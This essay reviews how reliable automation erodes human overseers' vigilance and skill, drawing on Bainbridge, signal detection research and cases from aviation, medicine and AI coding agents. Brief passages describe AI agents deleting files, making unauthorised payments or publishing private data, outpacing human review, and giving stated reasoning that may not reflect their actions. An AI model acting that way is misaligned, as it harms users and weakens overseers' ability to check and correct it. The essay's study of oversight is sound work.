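# How reliable automation erodes the vigilance and skill of the people who oversee it

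## What reviewers of automated systems do, and how their review can become nominal

A reviewer is someone who monitors an automated system or checks its outputs, and who steps in when it errs. Pilots do this with autopilots, and radiologists do it with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Programmers now do it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask for approval along the way. "Operator" is a narrower term for someone who runs a plant, a vehicle or an aircraft. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of this kind for high-risk AI systems, to address the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

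Human review works only if reviewers stay good at it, and there are long-standing reasons to doubt that they do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves its human supervisors least prepared for the moments when they are needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." This degradation involves several processes, which happen at very different speeds and have different remedies.

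### Noticing and acting

A reviewer has to notice when the system has erred, then correct the error or take over. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call these two processes monitoring and intervention in their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They describe monitoring as a search for cues, which succeeds only if the relevant cues reach the reviewer and the reviewer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still available and would address the risk.

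One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and gives each scan a probability score. Suppose the software scores a scan with a small bleed as clear. The error is caught only if the radiologist opens the images as well as the score, sees the bleed, recognises it as blood, and changes the report before a colleague sends the patient home.

The hard part of overseeing an automated system varies. A radiologist can correct an error with a few keystrokes, so nearly all the work is in noticing it. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects with a loud alarm doesn't have to detect the disconnection, but must take over an aircraft whose speed and attitude the autopilot has been managing for hours. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate error detection from handover, and a reviewer can be good at one and poor at the other.

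### Substantive and nominal oversight

Review can continue on paper after the reviewer has failed at either task. In substantive oversight, the reviewer examines the case and could detect and correct an error. Nominal oversight is still recorded as review but would rarely detect or correct one. As long as the system is right, both leave the same record of the case, the approval, the reviewer's name and the time. They differ only in what the reviewer would do if the system made an error.

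Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a person who watches a system, has the power to stop it, and rightly lets it run. This person doesn't change the output, but the watching still matters because a defective output "*would have been* prevented". They distinguish a gate, where the process cannot continue until someone approves, from a switch, where the process runs by itself but someone can interrupt it. In their view, only a person at a switch can be an overseer, while a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is part of the system. The distinction is useful to lawyers, but it does not determine whether review is substantive. Many people at gates do read what they approve. A switch also offers no protection if nobody is ready to use it, which is why Baum and Laux include preparedness and real capacity in their definition.

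*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective review. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to stay attentive and follow through on a decision, and want to reduce the risk. Review is ineffective if any one of these is missing. Sometimes the fault lies in the system rather than in the reviewer's mind. The paper describes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the software equivalent, an approval step that records the reviewer's click but gives it no power to change the action that follows. It recommends tracing a proposed action from the approval screen to its final effect to see whether a rejection blocks every path, and admits that the approval queue in its author's own system failed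 this audit.

Oversight can also be more or less substantive, depending on the kind of error. A reviewer may reliably stop an absurd output but almost never stop a plausible but wrong one. Anyone who claims that "a human checks it" therefore also needs to state how often the check would catch each kind of mistake.

### What rare errors do to the job

A hospital pharmacist might check 200 prescriptions a day, five days a week, after software has screened them for dangerous doses and interactions. The software makes an error when it passes a dangerous prescription. If its reliability (the share of cases it handles correctly) is 99.9 per cent, she encounters about one error per 1,000 prescriptions, or one a week. At 99.99 per cent, she encounters about one every ten weeks.

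The task on her screen has not changed, but errors are now much rarer. She has 2.4 minutes for each prescription in an eight-hour day, so on average she used to check for about 40 hours per error and now checks for 400. If errors fall at random, she has a better than one-in-three chance of going ten full weeks without one. In practice errors tend to bunch, for instance after a software update, which makes the stretches without errors even longer. She also learns about the system only from the errors that she or somebody else catches, so if she misses one and no harm comes to light, the software looks to her more reliable than it is.

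Her employer is no better informed. At one error per 10,000 cases, a pharmacist who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time. Over a working year she will face four or five errors, which is too few to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. A reviewer who catches only half of errors on average still has an almost 20 per cent chance of catching at least four out of five.

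*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says." This test is sound over a long enough run. But if the machine makes one error in 10,000 cases, a flawless pharmacist has about a 37 per cent chance of recording no justified override in ten weeks, and that chance falls to 5 per cent only after some thirty weeks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. This gives a quicker but more ambiguous warning, since people also get faster as they become skilled.

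The better software is no more dangerous than the old version, even if the pharmacist stops catching its rare errors. A pharmacist who caught nine in ten of the old version's errors let through one dangerous prescription per 10,000, and a pharmacist who catches none of the new version's errors lets through the same number. But the hospital presumably believes that it has both the better software and a careful check, and if so, it overestimates its safety tenfold.

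### Four ways to the same result

Her review could become nominal in four ways, and each would be sufficient by itself.

The fastest of these effects is the vigilance decrement, a decline in detecting rare signals over minutes to hours of continuous watching. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its laboratory study back to 1948. The pharmacist who would have stopped a tenfold overdose at nine in the morning overlooks it and approves the order at half past eleven, even though she knows how to check and means to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help but let the mind wander. They class this as a failure of self-control, in a sense that includes lapses good intentions do not prevent.

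Automation complacency, by contrast, means monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that its failures are missed or noticed late. It can set in after minutes of exposure or build up over months. Suppose the pharmacist used to open each patient's kidney results, because many drugs need a lower dose when the kidneys are weak, but stopped because the results never contradicted the software. She is now as likely to miss the error at nine, fully rested, as at half past eleven. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review of research on pilots and other operators, also separates attention that fades with time on task from the overtrust that very reliable systems produce. The definition of complacency requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject,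 refers to monitoring below "a normative rate", and somebody has to decide what that rate is. Checking a system less after it has proved reliable can be sensible, but it becomes complacency when the checking falls below what the remaining errors justify.

Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use, happens over months to years. In this case, the pharmacist is alert and opens the kidney results, but the software has been adjusting doses for three years and she no longer recognizes that the dose is too high. The time scale is approximate, because *Deskilling dilemma*, a 2026 opinion article on medicine, finds little systematic evidence on when AI-related skill loss begins or whom it affects.

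The slowest process takes years and can happen without any change in the pharmacist. When the hospital bought the software, its rules required a second pharmacist to confirm every high-risk drug. Nothing bad happened, so a manager waived the second check on busy days, and later on all days. The daily quota rose from 120 prescriptions to 200. Even a rested, sceptical and well-trained newcomer would now have 2.4 minutes per case and no second pharmacist, and would miss what the original routine was built to catch. Gaube and colleagues list a related obstacle to oversight, productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a system's output.

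Fixing one of these processes does not fix the others. A break restores the pharmacist's attention, but she still skips the kidney results afterwards. Planting known errors among the real cases might teach her to open the results again, but it will not by itself teach her to interpret them. A refresher course could do that, but it would not give her more time per prescription. Even if the hospital fully restores the old routine, the second pharmacist may still nod off over the two-hundredth case of the day. The processes also worsen one another, which is a reason to treat them early. A quota of 200 cases makes it hard for the pharmacist to open the kidney results, and when she stops opening them, she also stops practising how to interpret them.

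### What would count as evidence of erosion

Suppose the pharmacist now catches 40 per cent of dangerous prescriptions in a test. This is a bad result, but it does not show that her oversight has eroded, because it may have been nominal from the start. She may have caught 40 per cent before the software arrived, or she may have trained with the software and never acquired the skill. The job may also be one that nobody could do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study in which Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people were generally unable to perform the functions that the policies gave them.

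To show erosion, a researcher must either measure the same people more than once or compare similar groups with and without exposure to the automation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses such comparisons to define four effects exactly, for settings where a program recommends and a person decides. It compares the quality of decisions on the same date under four histories: the person has never had the program's help, has it today for the first time, has had it all along, or had it until yesterday and lost it today. In an invented example, people with these histories decide correctly in 80, 90, 84 and 72 per cent of cases, respectively.

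| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (δ) | help for the first time, against never | +10 points |
| Habituation (Δ) | help all along, against help for the first time | −6 points |
| Global (τ = δ + Δ) | help all along, against never | +4 points |
| Skilling (λ) | help just withdrawn, against never | −8 points |

An ordinary trial would correctly find a gain of 4 points and support using the program. It would not show that more than half of the initial benefit has worn off, or that the staff now do worse without the program than if they had never used it. Only a negative λ indicates a loss of unaided ability. A negative Δ is harder to interpret because it can occur either when people have come to accept everything or when they have come to ignore everything. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which has happened.

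Using a single date avoids the common mistake of attributing any change over time to habituation. If a program's benefit shrinks between January and December, repeated exposure may be the cause, but the staff have also gained a year's experience, the patients may be different, and the budget may be tighter. The change in benefit is τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ, and only Δₜ comes from habituation. To isolate it, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign people to always have help, never have it, start on staggered dates, or lose it on staggered dates. This design suits studies of complacency and skill decay. Studying the vigilance decrement requires measurements within a shift, and studying changes in an organisation's routines requires comparisons between organisations or over years, since colleagues in one hospital all work under the same relaxed rules.

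Rare errors again complicate the measurement. With software that is right 99.99 per cent of the time, the average quality of the pharmacist's decisions would barely change if she stopped reading altogether. A test therefore has to include tasks where the result depends on her own ability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measuring at intervals how many seeded errors (known mistakes placed among the real cases) a reviewer catches unaided. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of when firms should invest in workers' skills, proposes setting aside some tasks for people to do without AI and repeating the measurement over time. AI companies' usage logs can't replace these tests because, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they contain tasks and outputs but don't show whether the user could now do the work alone.

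Few studies meet these standards. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which 51 dealt in any way with behaviour that changes over repeated use. The most discussed field study of lost skill compared endoscopists' procedures before and after AI became routine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the objection that the two sets of patients differed in ways that affect what a doctor finds. Even *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), which argues that reliance on AI weakens attention, acknowledges that no study has yet tracked the same people's attention over several years of AI use.

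## Bainbridge's argument that reliable automation undermines its own supervisors

Engineers often automate a process because they think the people who run it are unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this makes those people more important and also leaves them worse prepared. Her paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own. It deals mainly with operators of industrial plants and takes some examples from aircraft. Her argument has five premises:

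1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which means watching the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, long-term knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing now.
3. People acquire and keep all three by controlling the process, and automation removes that work.
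4. Operators take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running.
5. People cannot watch for rare events for long, so an operator who only monitors may miss the moment to step in.

Automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone actively controlling the process could do well. Operators get less practice as the system works better, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

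The operator's remaining job can be even harder than Bainbridge describes, because it includes looking after the machine as well as doing the tasks that nobody could automate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, point out that she did not explicitly discuss the common assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything else. They cite a study of heart operations in which staff using new monitoring equipment had to work through an elaborate set-up routine before each procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

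### What operators lose when they stop operating

Bainbridge illustrates manual skill with studies of operators who had to move a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process settled smoothly, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator knows how the plant will respond and acts on that knowledge. Someone who has lost it has to make a change, wait for the instruments to show the effect, and then correct it. If the readings then swing, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged her last correction.

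In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, who worked on accident investigations at the US National Transportation Safety Board, applies this description to a cruise ship accident. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence the alarms. They handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn sharply, the second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators learn to do, but his corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

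The swings fit Bainbridge's account closely, but the accident is weak evidence that disuse causes such swings. The mate did not know which settings his seniors had chosen, and investigators also blamed inadequate training on the navigation system. Strauch does not indicate that the mate had once been better at steering by hand.

Knowledge of the process fades for a different reason, which is that people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge compares the operator's knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators also need a picture of the current state of the process, which consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings and takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take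 over from automation at once must act with a much less complete picture.

These abilities don't all fade at the same speed. An operator's mental picture of the plant can be out of date within minutes, while a manual skill may last for years. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites evidence that airline pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. An airline that tested only how its pilots handle the controls could therefore miss the larger decline in their thinking skills.

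Automation doesn't have to remove all of the operators' practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She mentions this to show how much people value their skill, but it also shows that managers partly decide whether that skill goes unused. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift.

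### When nobody needs to take over

The argument assumes that a person has to rescue the process, but Bainbridge would have the automatic system shut it down where that is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. If the process can safely go several minutes without intervention, the operator has time to work out what is happening. With less time, the operator needs responses practised so often on a realistic simulator that they take little thought. This works only if the designers have foreseen every category of failure.

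Some failures, such as those Bainbridge mentions in the pressurised water reactor, happen within seconds and without warning, so even a well-practised operator cannot help. She argues that these cases need reliable automatic protection at whatever cost. If engineers cannot provide it and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

Her argument therefore applies most strongly to processes that are too costly or dangerous to stop but fail slowly enough for a person to help. Many reviewers have an easier job. A pharmacist who doubts her software can set the prescription aside and call the doctor, so she needs knowledge far more than speed. A programmer can often discard an AI agent's bad draft. But Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files, make unauthorised payments or publish private data, and stopping an agent halfway does not undo these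 actions.

### Who notices when the alarm fails

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that a machine with audible alarms has to do the watching. She accepted that alarms don't share this human limitation, but argued that somebody must still notice when the alarm system stops working, and that operators will not effectively monitor equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. In an early description of nominal oversight, she added that managers could make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

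Such a failure occurred on the day of the North American blackout of 2003, when the alarm processor in the control centre of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, the operators received no new alarms after 14:14. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the processor. A failed alarm is hard to notice because a working one is also silent when nothing is wrong. Had the operators known, they could have warned neighbouring systems to watch the company's lines more closely.

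Bainbridge's answer was to install "alarms on alarms" if necessary. Two layers can be enough. If two independent devices each fail on one day in 1,000, both fail on one day in a million. Keeping them independent is difficult, however, because a single computer fault could disable both. She also favoured wiring the most important instruments directly to the control panel and using software displays only for detail, so that operators would not lose all their information at once.

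Automatic control can also hide a fault while it develops. A controller that compensates for a leak or a failing part keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate, and by then the process may be beyond control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747SP that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with steadily larger corrections until the aircraft entered a steep, spiralling dive. The pilots recovered only seconds before it would have hit the sea. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his instruments properly. Strauch uses the case to show how hard it is to monitor for hours, but it also illustrates how automation can mask a fault. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual changes, and that they "should fail obviously" instead of degrading gracefully as people do.

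Even when an alarm works perfectly, the operator learns from it only that something is wrong. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached the control centre almost immediately. The operators took them for signs of a column separation, a gap in the flow that can form where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. Operators close such a gap by raising the pressure, but in a ruptured pipe this drives out more oil. They ran the pumps for almost an hour and a half in total, and the misdiagnosis lasted more than 17 hours. The supervisors they called in agreed with the misdiagnosis. Bainbridge had also warned that a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge is no better able to take over than the operator.

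### The "impossible task"

A reviewer may be unable to judge a computer's decisions even when she is alert and every alarm works. Bainbridge argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, consider more factors and apply the criteria more accurately. The reviewer then cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" if her employer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, since she has no better judgement to apply.

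Suppose a computer makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in 99 per cent of cases. A reviewer deciding alone is right in 95 per cent, and her errors are independent of the computer's. In 10,000 cases they disagree 590 times, and the computer is right in 495 of these and the reviewer in 95. If she overrides the computer whenever they disagree, errors rise from 100 to 500. If she always defers to the computer, her review changes nothing. She can improve the result only if she has some way of recognising the 95 cases in which she is right and the computer is wrong.

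"Impossible" is too strong as a general claim, because a human reviewer can often check a computer's decision. The reviewer may know something the computer does not, such as that a patient has just vomited the last dose. Some answers are also easier to check than to find. A clerk who could never draw up a railway timetable can still see when one puts two trains on the same platform at once. An auditor can also spend a week on a decision that a computer made in a millisecond, provided that nothing irreversible happens before then. The task becomes impossible when the reviewer has less ability than the computer, no extra information, no simple test and no time.

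Bainbridge proposed that when operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is not the most efficient way. The employer then loses some of the advantage of buying the computer. AI agents have mostly developed in the opposite direction. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that some experienced developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Slowing the agent down would not be enough to let users follow its decisions, because its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

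### The generation after the manual operators

Bainbridge also briefly reports a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have these skills. The concern follows from her view of knowledge. If people come to understand a process only by controlling it and seeing the results, trainees who start as monitors will never understand it. Classroom teaching cannot replace this experience, because without practical exercises trainees will probably not understand or remember much of what they are taught. This is never-skilling, the failure to acquire an ability because automation did the work from which people learn it. Refresher courses cannot fix it, because they restore skills that people once had.

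If Bainbridge is right, the early record of an automated system is misleading. A hospital that tests its reviewers in the first few years after buying new software is testing people who trained without it. Their successors, who trained with it, may do worse under the same rules with the same software. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users of AI agents may likewise never learn the basics of the work they delegate.

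Automation can also hide a person's lack of skill. Strauch describes an airline captain who had failed his first flight examinations as a first officer and as a captain, and had trouble with instrument approaches each time. His new aircraft had an autopilot that could fly the approach path, which left him only the speed to control. This was enough for at least 90 days, while he flew in clear weather. In 1994, approaching Columbus, Ohio, in light snow and without outside visual cues, he concentrated on the flight path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

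Some automated functions were never performed manually. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that forced the nose down in two fatal accidents. Pilots and airlines did not know the software existed, so no pilot could have lost the skill of dealing with it. The need for training is greater in such cases than where skills have declined, because training has to create a competence that nobody has yet had.

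### Strauch's reassessment, and what accidents can show

Strauch concluded in 2017 that the ironies were unresolved and would remain so for the foreseeable future. No developer can credibly promise a system without faults, so regulators and the public will keep demanding that a person be available, and that person will have the job Bainbridge described. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) had reviewed cases from three fields and reached much the same view, finding that the ironies persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

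Strauch's most persuasive evidence is an error that pilots kept repeating. In 1984 a DC-10 landed in New York about 30 knots faster than the 155 its crew had selected, and ran off the runway. In 2009 a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam slowed to 107 knots instead of 144 and crashed. In 2013 a Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco at about 20 knots below the selected 132. Each crew had left the speed to an automatic throttle and failed to notice in time that it had stopped holding it. Identical errors are rare, because airlines and regulators study accident reports closely. Since this one recurred anyway, Strauch infers that knowing about the problem is not enough to remove it.

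He also explains why it persists. Designers add more functions than operators can master in the training they receive. Training costs money and earns none, so companies have little reason to exceed the legal minimum. The airline in the San Francisco accident told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

Strauch concedes that flying became much safer over the same period. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year, but when he wrote, the country had not had a fatal airline jet accident since the San Francisco crash. This improvement does not refute Bainbridge, who argued that people would be badly prepared for the failures that remained, not that failures would become more common. But it does mean that her argument alone is not enough to conclude that an automated system is more dangerous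 than the manual one it replaced.

Accident reports also cannot show how often human monitors fail, because they record only the takeovers that went wrong. Nobody investigates when a pilot sees the speed dropping and pushes the throttles forward. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on published cases makes it hard to determine how widespread the problems are.

Bainbridge argues that the design of the job contains a conflict. The employer wants someone who will leave the process alone while it runs well and handle it with more than usual skill when it does not. If these abilities depend on use to any degree, the job will not maintain them. This argument does not depend on accident counts, and hiring more conscientious operators does not remove the conflict. The employer must pay for practice outside normal running, arrange for the process to fail safely without a person,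 or accept an operator who handles failures poorly. Her conclusion about training is weaker, because it addresses what it costs to keep operators competent but not whether this is worth the money. A plant whose rare failures cost little might reasonably decide not to pay for the training.

How much practice an operator needs depends on how quickly unused skills fade, which has to be measured. If a skill lasts ten years without use, one refresher course a decade is enough to preserve it. If it fades within six weeks, the operator needs practice almost every month, and automation saves far less labour than its buyers expect. Apart from the half-hour limit on watching, Bainbridge gives no figures for how quickly or how far people's abilities decline.

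## The vigilance decrement, or missing more as a watch goes on

The half-hour limit on watching goes back to a wartime problem with radar. British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay had to spot the small blips that German submarines made on their radar screens. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, recounts that the airmen missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

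Mackworth imitated the airmen's task with a clock test, published in 1948. A hand moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps they saw. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end. Experiments with many other tasks have since shown much the same curve, with at least half of the total loss in the first 15 minutes. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that the curve describes group averages and that individuals rarely follow it. Relieving everyone after 30 minutes will therefore be too late for some people and too early for others.

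Mackworth also looked for ways to restore detection. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A watcher who reports fewer double jumps may have become worse at telling them from ordinary ones, or may want to be surer before reporting one. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Each event gives the watcher some evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amount varies, so an ordinary jump sometimes looks longer than a real double jump. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. A report is a hit if there was a signal and a false alarm if there was none.

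Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from signals and from non-signals, measured in standard deviations. (Psychologists often call it sensitivity, which in medicine means the share of sick people that a test identifies.) The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, and a higher value means that the watcher demands more evidence. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

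d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. An hour later, her hit rate is 60 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 3 per cent. The z values are now 0.25 and −1.88, so d′ is 2.13 and c is 0.81. The nearly constant d′ means she can still tell signals from noise as well as before, while the higher c means she is less willing to report a signal.

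The same fall in hits could have had other causes, and only the false alarms distinguish them:

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Later, if she reports less readily | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Later, if she discriminates less well | 60% | 24% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Later, if she ignores a quarter of events | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 | 0.6 |

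In the last case she is as good as ever when she is looking, but she sometimes looks away or daydreams. These lapses reduce hits and false alarms by the same proportion, so the formulas wrongly indicate both poorer discrimination and a stricter criterion.

The distinction matters to an employer because a manager who sees only a watcher's reports may think she is getting better at the job when she has just become reluctant to report. If 20 of 1,000 events are signals, she now catches 12 of them instead of 16, but her false alarms fall from 98 to 29.

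### The dispute over discrimination

Ever since researchers first applied the theory to watchkeeping, they have disagreed about which change occurs. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that both could be right. His review found that discrimination fell only if events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 a larger review by See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that discrimination also fell in many other kinds of task.

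Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged these findings in 2016. They noted that people in many vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but false alarms that are already near zero can barely fall, so only the drop in hits is visible, and that drop looks like lost discrimination.

Suppose a watcher's true d′ stays at 4.5 while a stricter criterion lowers her hits from 95 to 80 per cent. With 200 non-signals in each half of the watch, the expected number of false alarms is below one in either half, so the researcher probably records none both times. d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so researchers commonly enter half a false alarm instead. The calculated d′ then falls from about 4.5 to 3.6, although the watcher's discrimination has not changed.

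To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for a second group some were lures, which named creatures without four legs, and people made false alarms to them. Discrimination seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers analysed all the responses. When they compared only four-legged creatures with lures, discrimination did not fall, though the criterion still became stricter. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, gave the lure task to 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the results when they used measures that corrected for the low error rates.

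The experiment shows that the error can happen, but not that it explains every earlier result. In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature.

A better test varies how strong the signals are and plots the share that people report at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve, so people need a stronger signal before they report it. Poorer discrimination flattens the curve. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because a person who isn't looking misses even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and found all three changes. But when another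 team applied the method to a larger set of existing data, the apparent loss of discrimination turned out to be lapses.

McCarley's own group came to the same view in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026). They asked 356 people to report when two small marks on a noisy display were unusually far apart. They chose a pace of 40 displays a minute because it should encourage a loss of discrimination. The criterion became stricter and lapses increased, but a comparison of statistical models gave decisive evidence against a loss of discrimination. They also traced an earlier report of such a loss to a badly specified model. A conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, gives weaker support for this view. The criterion rose clearly and d′ did not change significantly,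 but this does not show that d′ stayed the same.

Some recent experiments still report falling discrimination. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports that d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it during an 18-minute task. However, the researchers calculated d′ from hits and false alarms, which can make lapses look like poorer discrimination. Klein and Feltmate consider it unwarranted to conclude that no task causes a loss of discrimination, and propose repeating the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid the known errors. On present evidence, the decrement usually results from a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses, and a true loss of discrimination occurs in only some tasks, if any.

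These two causes would lead a reviewer to make different mistakes. A reviewer with a stricter criterion for flagging problems passes the doubtful cases but still stops the glaring ones, while a reviewer whose attention has lapsed can pass even those.

### Why watchers decline

Resource theorists hold that watching is hard work, which uses up a limited mental reserve faster than the watcher can refill it. This would explain why several experiments have found steeper declines in more demanding tasks, and why lack of sleep makes the decline worse. The theory less easily explains why a telephone call should refill the reserve, or why McCarley and colleagues found no loss of discrimination in their 2026 study, even though they made the task demanding.

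Others think people miss more because watching is dull. With too little to do, people carry on mechanically or their minds wander. They do report more unrelated thoughts as a task goes on, and they perform better when researchers make it more varied. But boredom alone doesn't explain why making the task harder often worsens the decline. One study found a decline at low and high mental load but none in between, which would reconcile the two explanations, but a later experiment did not reproduce this result.

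A third account is that the reserve stays constant, but the mind wanders by default and people become less able to control it and keep it on the task as time passes. One study supports this with a small correlation between people's decline in vigilance and their decline in mental control. Another found that control did not decline over time.

Motivational theorists doubt that the watcher has lost any ability. They think people keep weighing, usually unconsciously, the value of continuing against that of whatever else they could be thinking about. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. The benefit of regular feedback also fits this view. Yet rewards have helped only briefly, and airmen hunting submarines presumably cared about finding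 them.

None of this directly explains why the criterion becomes stricter. An older explanation is that people may begin a watch expecting too many signals, learn how rare they are, and report fewer to match. A review of 30 published studies supported this account. Training studies also support it, since people who practise with frequent signals later detect more than people who practise with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test. This is one argument for giving reviewers seeded errors. But expectation cannot be the full explanation, because a telephone call during a watch can improve detection without changing what the watcher has learnt about how rare signals are.

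These accounts are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Expectation could raise the criterion while boredom or weakening control causes the lapses, and Lupiáñez and colleagues also conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence.

### Missing rare targets without a long watch

The airmen had to catch a brief blip at an unpredictable moment. Many reviewers instead examine cases one at a time, and each case stays on the screen until they decide. They can still miss rare errors because of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a target more often when it seldom appears.

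Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Their participants looked for tools among pictures of other objects, in a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

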